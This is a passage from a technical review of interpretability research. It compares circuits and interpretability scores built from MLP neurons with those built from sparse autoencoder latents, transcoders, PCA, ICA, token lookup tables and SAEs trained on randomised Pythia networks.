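Llama needs the half rule because its MLP blocks are gated. Each hidden activation is the product of two values, a gate value that has passed through the nonlinear function and a second value that has not. For example, with an input x = 1, a gate value of 2x and a second value of 3x, the frozen factor σ(2) is 0.881 and the hidden activation is 0.881 × 2x × 3x, or 5.28. Its gradient is 10.57. Multiplying that by x credits the input with 10.57, twice the activation, and the credit would double again at every later gated block on the path. The half rule halves the credit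 to 5.28, so it adds up correctly from layer to layer.

Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the nodes. They tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so a poor approximation could lead them to choose bad neurons but couldn't inflate a circuit's faithfulness.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of MLP-output latents. A neuron is counted once for each token position where it appears in the circuit. In the prepositional-phrase template, for instance, a neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages appears at both the subject and the preposition.

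RelP greatly improved the neuron circuits, slightly improved circuits of MLP-output latents, and did not improve circuits of residual stream latents. Picking the top-scoring nodes shows only that a circuit of a given size is enough. A better search might find a smaller one, so a future attribution method could favour latents again. But much of the earlier gap disappeared when only the scoring method changed, so the gap cannot be treated as a fixed property of neurons.

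### Tests of the result

The paired sentences make the search easier, because subtracting one from the other cancels everything except the subject's number. Most behaviours don't come with such pairs. Arora and colleagues repeated the search using only the original sentences, multiplying each activation by its gradient. Circuits built from hidden activations were again considerably smaller than those built from the alternatives, and RelP again did better than Integrated Gradients. The results also held when they set the removed activations to zero instead of to their averages.

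Arora and colleagues also repeated the paired test on two Gemma 2 models, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents for both and a 65,000-latent version for the smaller model. In the smaller model, circuits built from hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. They describe neurons there as approaching SAE performance or competitive with it, a weaker claim than the equality they report for Llama. Wider SAEs did not produce noticeably smaller circuits.

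The benchmark's design favours the SAEs in one way. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the benchmark includes the leftover error in a circuit as a separate node if its attribution score is high enough. This node is a vector of 4,096 numbers that no latent explains. Neurons have no reconstruction error, so they matched the latents without any such nodes.

The choice of task probably favours neurons. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, frequent and important features got their own directions, while rarer ones shared. Grammatical number matters in almost every English sentence, so it is a good candidate for dedicated neurons. A rare concept, such as one particular disease or programming library, would be a harder test because, under superposition, neurons should fail on such concepts. Four short templates with 40 test pairs each can't settle whether they do.

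### Small circuits whose parts are hard to describe

A circuit of only 200 neurons could still be unreadable if each neuron responds to a mixture of things. Arora and colleagues offer some evidence on this from automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons. Language models wrote 20 candidates for each description, and a simulator picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. Neurons in this model can be positive or negative, so each gets two descriptions, one for each sign.

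Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for the prepositional-phrase template. Many neurons had an obvious connection to grammar. The highest-scoring one responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another responds positively at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negatively to plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Both clearly relate to grammatical number, but neither can be fully described in a few words. The automatic descriptions are often worse. For example, Arora and colleagues connect one neuron with plural subjects in English, but the automatic description of its positive activations is about the Portuguese word "podem".

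They also traced a circuit for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had used learned dictionaries to study this task in a different model. For the Dallas question, after excluding 12 neurons that were active everywhere, they used RelP to pick out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They then chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the categories Lindsey and colleagues had reported.

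To check the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a constant and looked at what the model predicted next. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction, but doing so in the group for the general idea of a state did not. On most of a set of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

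This is good evidence that individual neurons can carry identifiable steps of a computation, but weaker evidence that neuron circuits are readable, because the researchers selected the 23 neurons for their descriptions and left 234 others unexplained. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", which a reader would connect to Austin only if they already knew the answer.

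In a more systematic test, Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems and searched for neurons whose attribution scores revealed the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that separated problems with that last digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Chance is 0.5, and an AUROC of 0.1 is as informative as 0.9 with the sign reversed. The search used the correct labels to choose the best neuron for each digit, so it shows that such neurons exist, but not that someone would recognise them without knowing what to look for.

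The number of connections is another obstacle. On the agreement task, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 edges between 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons and writing better descriptions. They compare the sizes of neuron and latent circuits but not the accuracy of the descriptions, so SAEs could still be easier to read.

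### Do latents give more stable circuits?

A circuit is more useful as an explanation if it stays the same across examples but differs between tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and compared neurons with SAE latents in one model, Gemma-2-2B.

They used six tasks, including addition, logic problems and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units they kept in at least half of its examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's kept units that belong to its task's circuit. The specificity gap compares how much accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit with how much it loses on average when they remove another task's circuit.

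| Gemma-2-2B, average over six tasks | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Units in a task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

The latents' higher reuse comes mostly from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% and 10%. Both are far below the figures for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which reached at least 91% on every task. A dictionary with four times as many latents showed the same pattern in the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked.

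Much of the tenfold difference in size between neuron and latent circuits follows from how the researchers chose the units. Most latents are inactive on any given sentence, so only 10,700 to 31,100 of them received a score on each example, and the top 10% was between 1,070 and 3,110 latents. All 239,616 neurons received scores, so the top 10% was about 23,960. Neuron circuits thus started out 8 to 22 times larger. Testing whether neurons really need more units would require comparing circuits of equal size, as Arora and colleagues did by varying the size for both.

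The two dictionaries also cover different parts of the network. These SAEs describe the residual stream, which includes the output of attention blocks, while the neurons come only from MLP blocks. Li and Subramani also left the SAEs' error unchanged when they removed latents, and this error ranged from 6% of the variance at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. Some information about a task could have survived in the error, which would make the latents look less necessary than they are.

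Despite these differences, removing a task's latents did about as much damage as removing its neurons, and the damage was about as specific. If latents matched the network's concepts much better than neurons do, we would expect a larger difference in at least one of these two respects. Li and Subramani call their evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single model.

### Separating concepts in the residual stream

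The strongest recent results in favour of SAEs come from Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They measured how differently a unit responds to different labelled concepts, such as parts of speech or news topics. For example, a unit could be active on both sports and business articles, but much more strongly on sports.

Their score builds on the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For k concepts, they estimate the distribution of a unit's activations on each concept, then average the k distributions to get a mixture. The divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the separate distributions:

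JSD = H(mixture) − average of H(each concept's distribution)

If the distributions are identical, the mixture is no more uncertain than its parts and the JSD is 0. If they don't overlap at all, knowing the activation reveals the concept, and the JSD reaches its maximum of log₂ k bits. The separability score is √(JSD / log₂ k), averaged over all units, so it runs from 0 to 1. For Gemma-2-2B, Fereidouni and colleagues report:

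| Dataset | Network's own coordinates | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents outperform the neurons on every dataset, but the neurons are a weak baseline. Fereidouni and colleagues define a neuron as a coordinate of a transformer layer's hidden state, and in their intervention experiments they used the residual stream after the last block. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to separate concepts well. The result is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding because the two studies compared latents with different baselines.

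The score also favours units that are rarely active, because it assigns a perfect 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. A latent active on a single news article would score 1 whatever it represented. With four equally common topics, a latent active on two random articles would have a one in four chance of scoring 1. Coordinates of the residual stream are active on every input, so they can't get this advantage. An SAE with random directions would be a useful control, since its latents could also be rarely active.

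*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out that the score also depends on labels that somebody has to supply. A latent that responds to both football and chess could score perfectly on news topics, because both count as sport. A latent that responds only to commas would score close to 0 if commas were equally common in every topic, even though it has one clear meaning.

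Fereidouni and colleagues' second experiment avoids some of these problems by testing whether the units are useful. They tried to make the model fail on one concept without affecting its performance on the others. Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation in proportion, so an activation with a 90% probability keeps a tenth of its value. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others.

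On news topics, selectivity in Gemma was 0.35 with the network's own coordinates and between 0.58 and 0.63 with four SAEs. Across all datasets and two measures of selectivity, the SAEs did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers set the chosen units to zero instead, the SAEs did better in only 19 of 40, so their advantage depends on how the intervention uses the latents.

In a second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using the SAE instead of the network's own coordinates raised selectivity on news topics from 0.18 to 0.49 but did more damage to general language prediction. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, increased by 0.18 with the network's own coordinates and by 4.24 with latents. Across the five datasets, the increase was 11 to 79 times larger with the SAE. In Gemma, it was small with either set of units.

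Hidden activations would have been a better baseline for both experiments. Without that baseline, the results support the claim that latents separate concepts better than arbitrary coordinates do, but they don't show whether learning a dictionary was necessary for that improvement.

### Transcoders

Transcoders are a more direct alternative to neurons than SAEs are. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single vector. The transcoder's latents take the place of the block's neurons. A cross-layer transcoder extends this by letting latents in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders for the Dallas question.

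The obvious control is to apply the same tracing method to the network's original neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, Ameisen and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced the method for cross-layer transcoders, doesn't include this control. It does compare the transcoders with neurons, but it selects the neurons by how active they are.

Activity is a poor criterion for choosing neurons because a neuron can be strongly active on every input and contribute nothing specific to the task, like the 12 that Arora and colleagues excluded by hand, while a weakly active neuron can determine the answer. Selecting by activity therefore risks making neurons look worse because of how they are measured, as using MLP outputs did. Arora and colleagues' only evidence on transcoders is that they found similar groups of neurons in a different model, which doesn't show whether transcoders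 or neurons give smaller or more faithful circuits. They recommend comparing every new dictionary method with MLP neurons. For a transcoder, that would mean scoring its latents and the neurons they replace with the same attribution method, in the same model and at equal circuit sizes.

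## Learned dictionaries compared with PCA, random directions and token lookup

Neurons are a natural baseline inside an MLP block, but the residual stream has no comparable units, so researchers who want to decompose it need another source of directions. Training an SAE to find them takes a lot of compute. PCA, independent component analysis (ICA), random directions and a table of tokens all take less, and any of them might achieve part of the score that an SAE gets.

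### What each method does to the same activations

PCA's directions are perpendicular and ordered by variance. ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent, so that knowing one coefficient gives no information about the others, and these directions need not be perpendicular. In practice, it searches for coefficients whose distribution is far from Gaussian. A sparse feature's coefficient has such a distribution because it is zero on most tokens and large on a few.

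Suppose two features in a plane have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each is present at strength 1 on a tenth of tokens, independently of the other. The first principal component lies halfway between them. Projecting either feature onto it gives 0.89, so it looks polysemantic. Projecting onto the second component gives 0.45 for one feature and −0.45 for the other. ICA can recover both directions. If a third feature shares the plane, though, ICA can't recover all three, because it finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, a limit that SAEs don't have.

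In 768 dimensions, the closest of 25,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with a given feature's direction, so a random dictionary is very unlikely to contain the feature.

A token lookup table stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2 small, that is about 39 million numbers, twice as many as in the decoder of the 25,000-latent SAE from the earlier bit count.

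| Method | Number of directions | Active parts per token |
|---|---|---|
| PCA or ICA | At most the number of dimensions | All of them, unless the researcher sets a limit |
| Random directions | Any number | All, or roughly half if negative values become zero |
| Token table | One per vocabulary entry | One |
| SAE | Any number, usually several per dimension | Often 20 to 200 |

A comparison that ignores these differences can favour either side.

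### Auto-interpretability in a small model

Huben and colleagues compared SAE latents with PCA, ICA, random directions and the residual stream's own coordinates. Their main test used Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 512 coordinates in the residual stream, and SAEs with 1,024 latents. They scored 150 directions per method by simulation, using GPT-4 to explain each direction and GPT-3.5 to score the explanation. Each test used five strongly activating passages and five random ones.

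SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in layer 5, the last, the SAE was barely ahead of the baselines. Individual scores varied widely even where the SAE did well. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The highest-scoring of these was supposed to activate on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns.

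ICA was the strongest baseline. Huben and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million residual stream activations because it converged slowly, while they trained their SAEs on 5 to 50 million. They gave PCA as much data as the SAEs. More data might have improved ICA's results, so the SAEs' lead over ICA is less certain than their lead over PCA.

Latents whose activity had heavier tails, as measured by kurtosis, tended to score higher. This fits ICA's relative success, since ICA looks for directions with non-Gaussian activity. However, the correlation between kurtosis and score is weak, and the paper reports it as 0.15 in its table but 0.24 in its text.

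The residual stream's own coordinates scored no better than random directions. This supports the earlier argument that those coordinates are a weak baseline, and it makes the large advantage that Fereidouni and colleagues found for SAEs over them less impressive.

Huben and colleagues trained dictionaries with fewer latents than dimensions and found that they scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones. The dictionaries' advantage over PCA in interpretability therefore did not depend on having more directions, although larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better.

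The other check concerned sparsity. A principal component is active on everything to one side of a plane through the origin. A latent also has a threshold, always positive in practice, so it is active on a smaller region. That could make it easier to describe even if its direction were no better. Huben and colleagues limited PCA and ICA to the average number of latents that an SAE used at the same layer, choosing the active directions separately for each token. This closed only a small part of the gap, which suggests that the SAE's directions, or its way of choosing between them, made its latents easier to describe. The control doesn't show whether this was because the latents tracked individual tokens.

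### Editing names with latents or principal components

Huben and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model must work out which of two people receives something. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the next word should be "Bob". They created a counterfactual sentence by replacing Bob with Vanessa, then tried to make Pythia-410M behave as if it had read that sentence while changing as few parts of its activations as possible.

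If c is a part's coefficient on the original sentence, c̄ its coefficient on the counterfactual and f its direction, the edited activation is:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ

The sum runs over the parts the researchers chose to change. A search algorithm ranked the parts separately for each dictionary, using 50 examples. The researchers measured how far the model's predictions remained from its predictions on the counterfactual sentence.

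At layer 11, a given change took fewer parts and smaller edits with SAE latents than with principal components. A dictionary of the same kind trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage seems to come from sparsity.

PCA does better when the edit has to be complete. Changing every principal component replaces the whole activation, which makes the predictions match exactly. An SAE can't change the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, and the sparser dictionaries stopped further from the target. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with SAE reconstructions, which lack this part, increased perplexity from 25 to 40, whereas full PCA would have left it at 25.

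### PCA in SAEBench

The newer *SAEBench* includes PCA in all its charts, but does not match it to the SAEs on the number of active latents. The paper fits PCA to 200 million activations and treats every component as a latent, with the average activation as a bias. In Gemma-2-2B, this gives 2,304 latents, nearly all active on every token. The main SAEs have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between roughly 20 and 1,000.

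PCA gets a perfect reconstruction score because it discards nothing, so that score is not evidence that PCA provides a useful decomposition.

On auto-interpretability, SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, scored well above PCA, MLP neurons and the residual stream's coordinates. In this test, a language model has to pick out four activating passages from a set of 14, where the other ten are drawn at random. This suits sparse latents, which are inactive on most random text. A principal component is nonzero almost everywhere, so random passages also activate it, at least weakly. Huben and colleagues' control for sparsity would be especially useful here.

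On sparse probing, PCA came closest to the SAEs when the classifier could use only one latent or component, and the SAEs' lead grew substantially when it could use five. If SAEs usually gave each concept its own latent, we might expect their lead to be largest with one. *SAEBench* suggests that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. Some of the lead could also come from the SAEs offering more candidates. The project page for *SAEBench* notes that PCA can't have more components than the model has dimensions, so a classifier choosing from 65,000 latents has 28 times as many options as one choosing from 2,304 components.

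For causal editing (RAVEL) and targeted probe perturbation, the mismatch could help PCA. Both scores tended to be best for SAEs with an L0 above 400, and PCA's L0 is 2,304, so a good PCA score on either might come from its many active parts rather than its directions. *SAEBench* acknowledges that baselines outperform SAEs on several of its tasks. It also advises researchers to compare methods across a range of L0 values, because many of its scores depend strongly on sparsity, but it tests PCA at only one.

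### Giving PCA the same freedom to choose

With PCA, a researcher can keep the k largest coefficients on each token, rather than the same k leading components for every token. The selection can then vary by token, as in a TopK SAE, though there are still fewer PCA components than SAE latents.

Delisle and Tan tested both versions with 64 active coefficients, against SAEs with four latents per dimension. The SAEs reconstructed activations better than either version, even after the researchers excluded the dominant first component from the error, though the SAEs still left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing components for each token therefore does not fully explain the SAEs' advantage in these models. PCA's disadvantage is also specific to counting active coefficients. As shown earlier, its many rough coefficients can take about as many bits as an SAE's few precise ones.

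*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs with PCA on two sets of vectors that describe places on Earth, AlphaEarth and Tessera. With 16 coefficients per pixel, PCA explained 88% of the variance in AlphaEarth and 72% in Tessera when it could choose its components separately for each pixel. This closed 67% and 50% of the gap between ordinary PCA, which uses the same components for every pixel, and a BatchTopK SAE. At least half of the SAE's apparent advantage over ordinary PCA therefore came from choosing components for each pixel, which doesn't require a learned dictionary.

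The same selection rule explained only 71% and 49% when applied to the raw coordinates instead of principal components. PCA's directions clearly helped, so the freedom to select was not enough by itself. These percentages may not carry over to language models, but they show why an SAE should be compared with the version of PCA that selects components.

ICA also remains competitive in some settings. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) compared ICA and other classical methods with SAEs on vectors that summarise what people buy or watch, matching the average number of active parts. SAEs did significantly better than every classical method on lift, which measures how much more common a behaviour is among users whose vectors activate a part. ICA came closest to the SAEs on AUROC, which measures how well a part separates users with a property from those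 without it, and tied with them at identifying life events.

On the shopping data, ICA had 128 directions and the SAE had 512 latents. With the same number active per user, the average ICA direction must be active for about four times as many users as the average latent. This helps ICA cover more users but makes it harder for any one direction to be specific to a rare behaviour.

### Latents that stand for tokens

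Many latents may only identify the current token, which a lookup table could do just as well. Huben and colleagues found latents that were active only on apostrophes, full stops, newline characters or the word "the".

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. At layer 8, they fed each token to the model alone, after the usual start marker, and found that 76% of the latents responded to at least one token. They also labelled the first 21 latents by hand and classified 13 as responding to one token or a collection of single tokens, such as "told", "example" or words for units of time.

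Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to two properties of the training data. Even in later layers, the last few tokens largely determine an activation, and in GPT-2 the last three are usually enough to approximate it well. Some short sequences also occur millions of times more often than others. An SAE can therefore reduce its average error by devoting latents to the most common tokens and sequences. Consistent with this explanation, the SAE's error was lower on more frequent tokens.

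Larger dictionaries make the problem worse in one respect, because each latent responded to a smaller set of tokens as the number of latents grew. That could make the latents easier to describe without making them more informative about how the model uses context.

These results suggest that the SAEs' lead in Huben and colleagues' comparison may come largely from responses to single tokens. The lead was largest in early layers, where Dooms and Wilhelm found such responses most common. PCA and random directions tend to mix many tokens, so an SAE could beat them even if it had mostly learned to represent individual tokens. Huben and colleagues did not test a token lookup table, so we can't know how much of the SAEs' lead it would have matched.

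Some token-based latents are nontrivial. Among the apostrophe latents, one responded in words such as "I'll" and another in words such as "don't". A table with one entry for the apostrophe could not distinguish the two. Removing a third apostrophe latent mainly reduced the model's prediction of a following "s", as one would expect. A latent that represents a token can therefore matter to the model even if a lookup table could have supplied it.

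### Subtracting what a token table could explain

Dooms and Wilhelm's solution is to include the table in the SAE. Their tokenized SAE adds a vector for the current token, t, to the reconstruction:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

The encoder is unchanged. Each entry in the table starts as the model's activation on that token without context, and is then trained along with everything else. Latents no longer have to reconstruct what the table provides, so they can specialise in what context adds.

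On layer 8 of GPT-2, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. At an L0 of 30, this means one entry in the token lookup table replaces seven or eight active latents. Fewer than 5% of the latents in these SAEs responded to any single token presented alone.

In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, the lookup table helped less at the deeper layer. Replacing activations with ordinary SAE reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 7.6% at layer 12 and 15.5% at layer 20. Adding the table reduced these increases to 4.5% and 12.1%, cuts of 41% and 22%. Dooms and Wilhelm trained these SAEs on only 70 million tokens, so longer training could change the difference.

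Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. On a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), average complexity was 1.7 for a TopK SAE and 3.0 for its tokenized version. The public SAE scored 2.5, so the tokenized version improved on it by much less. The researchers call the ratings preliminary because the samples were small.

A researcher can also correct the scores of an existing SAE without retraining it. The usual explained variance gives credit for doing better than the average activation, μ. Replacing μ with μₜ, the average activation on the current token, gives credit only for doing better than the table:

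explained variance beyond tokens = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μₜ‖²

Suppose an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, so its ordinary score is 0.90. If the token lookup table leaves 40% unexplained, the corrected score is 0.75, and the SAE has captured most of the variance that depends on context. If the table leaves only 12%, the corrected score is 0.17, and the SAE explains little more than the table does.

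A similar correction works for auto-interpretability. Let z be a latent's activity. The best prediction of z from the token alone is its average activity on that token, E[z|t]. The correlation between this prediction and z is:

η = √(Var(E[z|t]) / Var(z))

A token lookup table shows what simulation score a description can get without using context. For example, if token identity accounts for 64% of the variance in a latent's activity, a table can reach 0.8. A description that also scores 0.8 may have captured nothing beyond token identity. Researchers should estimate the table on one set of text and test it on another, because otherwise rare tokens would make it look too accurate.

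The simplest correction for detection is to choose non-activating test passages that contain the same tokens as the passages that activate the latent. Matching against a word list can't separate the two sets, so it should score about 50%. Any higher score must depend on context.

Dooms and Wilhelm did not calculate these corrected scores. A single-token table would still miss the two-token patterns, which they found to be even more common. A table of token pairs would be a stronger baseline, but with GPT-2's vocabulary it could need up to 2.5 billion entries, so researchers would have to limit it to common pairs.

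### Probing, steering and supervised dictionaries

Some comparisons measure whether latents help with a practical task, rather than what the latents mean. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes did as well as probes on SAE latents, or better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists a test based on their work among those now in *SAEBench*.

Steering, which means altering activations to change what a model writes, produced a similar dispute. *AxBench* (2025) concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at it. A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that this was partly due to the labels used to choose latents, which were automatic descriptions from the public website Neuronpedia. With a different labelling method, SAEs performed on par with *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small change to its weights. This is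 a large improvement on the original SAE results, but parity with LoRA is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. A steering score depends on both the latents and their labels, so a low score need not mean that the directions are bad.

Even a decisive win for a supervised method would not settle whether SAEs simplify activations. Training a probe to detect French takes labelled examples and produces one direction. The probe doesn't describe the rest of the activation, so it has no reconstruction error or L0 to compare with an SAE's. If it detects French better than any latent does, the probe is the better tool for that task. The SAE might still offer a simpler description of the whole activation, and it might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to label. An SAE could also win at probing with a dictionary too large for anyone to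 understand.

A supervised method gives better evidence about simplicity if it also has to reconstruct activations. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a supervised dictionary to reconstruct GPT-2 small's activations on the IOI task. They labelled each sentence with three attributes: the name of the person receiving something, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first. The dictionary's entries correspond to the possible values of these attributes.

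Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with this dictionary in three tests. They checked whether reconstructions preserved the information needed for the task, how many parts they had to change to edit an attribute, and how well each part's activity matched an attribute. The editing test did not require latents to match the chosen attributes, because an algorithm could pick whichever latents brought each sentence's activation closest to its counterfactual.

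The SAEs found interpretable latents but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained only on IOI sentences needed fewer changes than those trained on general web text, but neither matched the supervised dictionary. When two attributes differed even slightly in magnitude, an SAE tended to learn only the larger one. For an attribute with two values, it often learned far more than two latents, many without a clear meaning. The supervised dictionary shows that, at least for this task, a simpler description of these activations existed that the SAEs did not find.

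## Dictionaries trained on networks that have learned nothing

The baselines so far all use the trained network and change how its activations are decomposed. Heap and colleagues instead trained SAEs on randomised language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim between versions of their paper. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* concluded that latents from random and trained networks are about equally interpretable. The ICLR 2026 version has a title about metrics and concludes that the common scores are similar for trained and random networks "in many settings". This claim is safer because the latents differ in their own data.

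### Five versions of each network

The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training began. At each of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues compared five versions of the network:

- **Trained**: the finished model.
- **Fully re-randomised**: Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. The noise has the same mean and variance as the matrix it replaces.
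- **Re-randomised except for embeddings**: the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices.
- **Step 0**: the model's real starting weights, before any training.
- **Control**: the trained model, with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding. The word "the" enters the network as a different random vector every time it occurs.

Only the step 0 network has learned nothing. The re-randomised networks keep the scale of the trained weights, and one also keeps the trained embeddings. The SAEs for re-randomised networks behaved more like those for the trained network than the step 0 SAEs did, most visibly in the total activity of their latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the scale of the weights is the reason. Some of the similarity between trained and re-randomised networks may therefore come from training, though not from any concept that training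 produced.

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, with 32 latents active per token. In Pythia-6.9B, they trained an SAE at every fourth layer, each with 262,144 latents. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and made the predictions.

A random control takes considerable compute. The experiments on one version of Pythia-6.9B took about 70 hours on a single GPU, whether or not the network had been trained.

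### What the scores showed

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing curves for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In Pythia-70M, the random networks scored relatively low, but the gap between them and the trained network narrowed as the models grew. Fuzzing scores rose with model size in every version except the control. They fell with depth in the 70M, 160M and 410M models but did not decline overall in the 1B model. Detection scores showed similar patterns.

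Heap and colleagues also report scores for individual latents from Pythia-6.9B, two chosen at random per layer. The 16 latents from the trained network have an average AUROC of 0.85, and the 16 from the control average 0.49. In the network that kept its trained embeddings, ten latents from layers 0 to 16 average 0.83, compared with 0.92 for ten trained latents from the same layers. But the trained latents from layers 20 to 28 average 0.75. These samples are far too small to rank the networks, but they suggest that depth can change a score as much as randomising the weights does.

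Explained variance gave much the same result. The SAEs reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's, and often did far worse on the control. The likely reason, as with the earlier bit counts, is that Gaussian noise is the least structured input possible for a given mean and variance. Heap and colleagues expect such noise to become less Gaussian, and so easier to reconstruct, as it passes through the layers. That does not fit well with their finding that the control's reconstruction errors tended to grow with depth.

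The remaining standard score, recovered loss, makes sense only for a trained network. It is the increase in prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, divided by the increase when zeros replace them. If a trained model's loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 with reconstructions and to 10.0 with zeros, the ratio is 0.3/7.0, or about 4%, so the SAE has preserved nearly everything the model needs. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. If a random network's loss is already near that level, both increases are close to zero and their ratio is noise.

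The similarity between trained and random networks didn't depend much on how the SAEs were built. It persisted in the 70M and 410M models with ten times as much training data, and in the 160M model with between 16 and 128 latents per dimension. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues also trained an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. It was clearly worse on explained variance and recovered loss, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar to those of the standard SAEs, which had 32 times as many latents. The score was therefore insensitive both to a large change in the dictionary and to the removal of everything the network had learned.

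The control's input is noise, so its activations can't depend on the text, and it is almost certain to score near 0.5. This confirms that the scoring procedure doesn't produce high scores for everything. When a random network scores far above the control, this shows that the network's activations still carry information about the text, but not whether it matches the trained network.

### Latents that follow a single token

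Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to give simpler latents, and they measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity over token types. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and calculated the share of its total activity, p(t), that falls on each token type t. The entropy is:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

A latent active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and the entropy rises as activity spreads over more tokens. A latent equally active on eight tokens would have an entropy of 3 bits. The printed values are all below 1, so the researchers presumably rescaled them.

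Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, while in the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise. The printed latents from Pythia-6.9B fit this pattern. Those from the trained network average 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 and 0.52 in layers 16 to 28. At layers 12 and 16, the four latents from the network with random weights and trained embeddings average 0.05, while the four from the trained network average 0.39.

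Two latents illustrate low entropy. One from the step 0 network is active on "trainers", with strengths of 13.1, 13.1 and 13.0 in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Another, from the fully re-randomised network, is active on "Stark" in Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. These passages are among those that activate each latent most strongly, so similar strengths are expected, but a latent that depended on meaning should not respond this strongly to all three.

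| Pythia-6.9B latent | Layer | What activates it | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 12 | "hand" | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 4 | "scar", as in "Oscar" and "scarred" | 0.347 | 0.620 |
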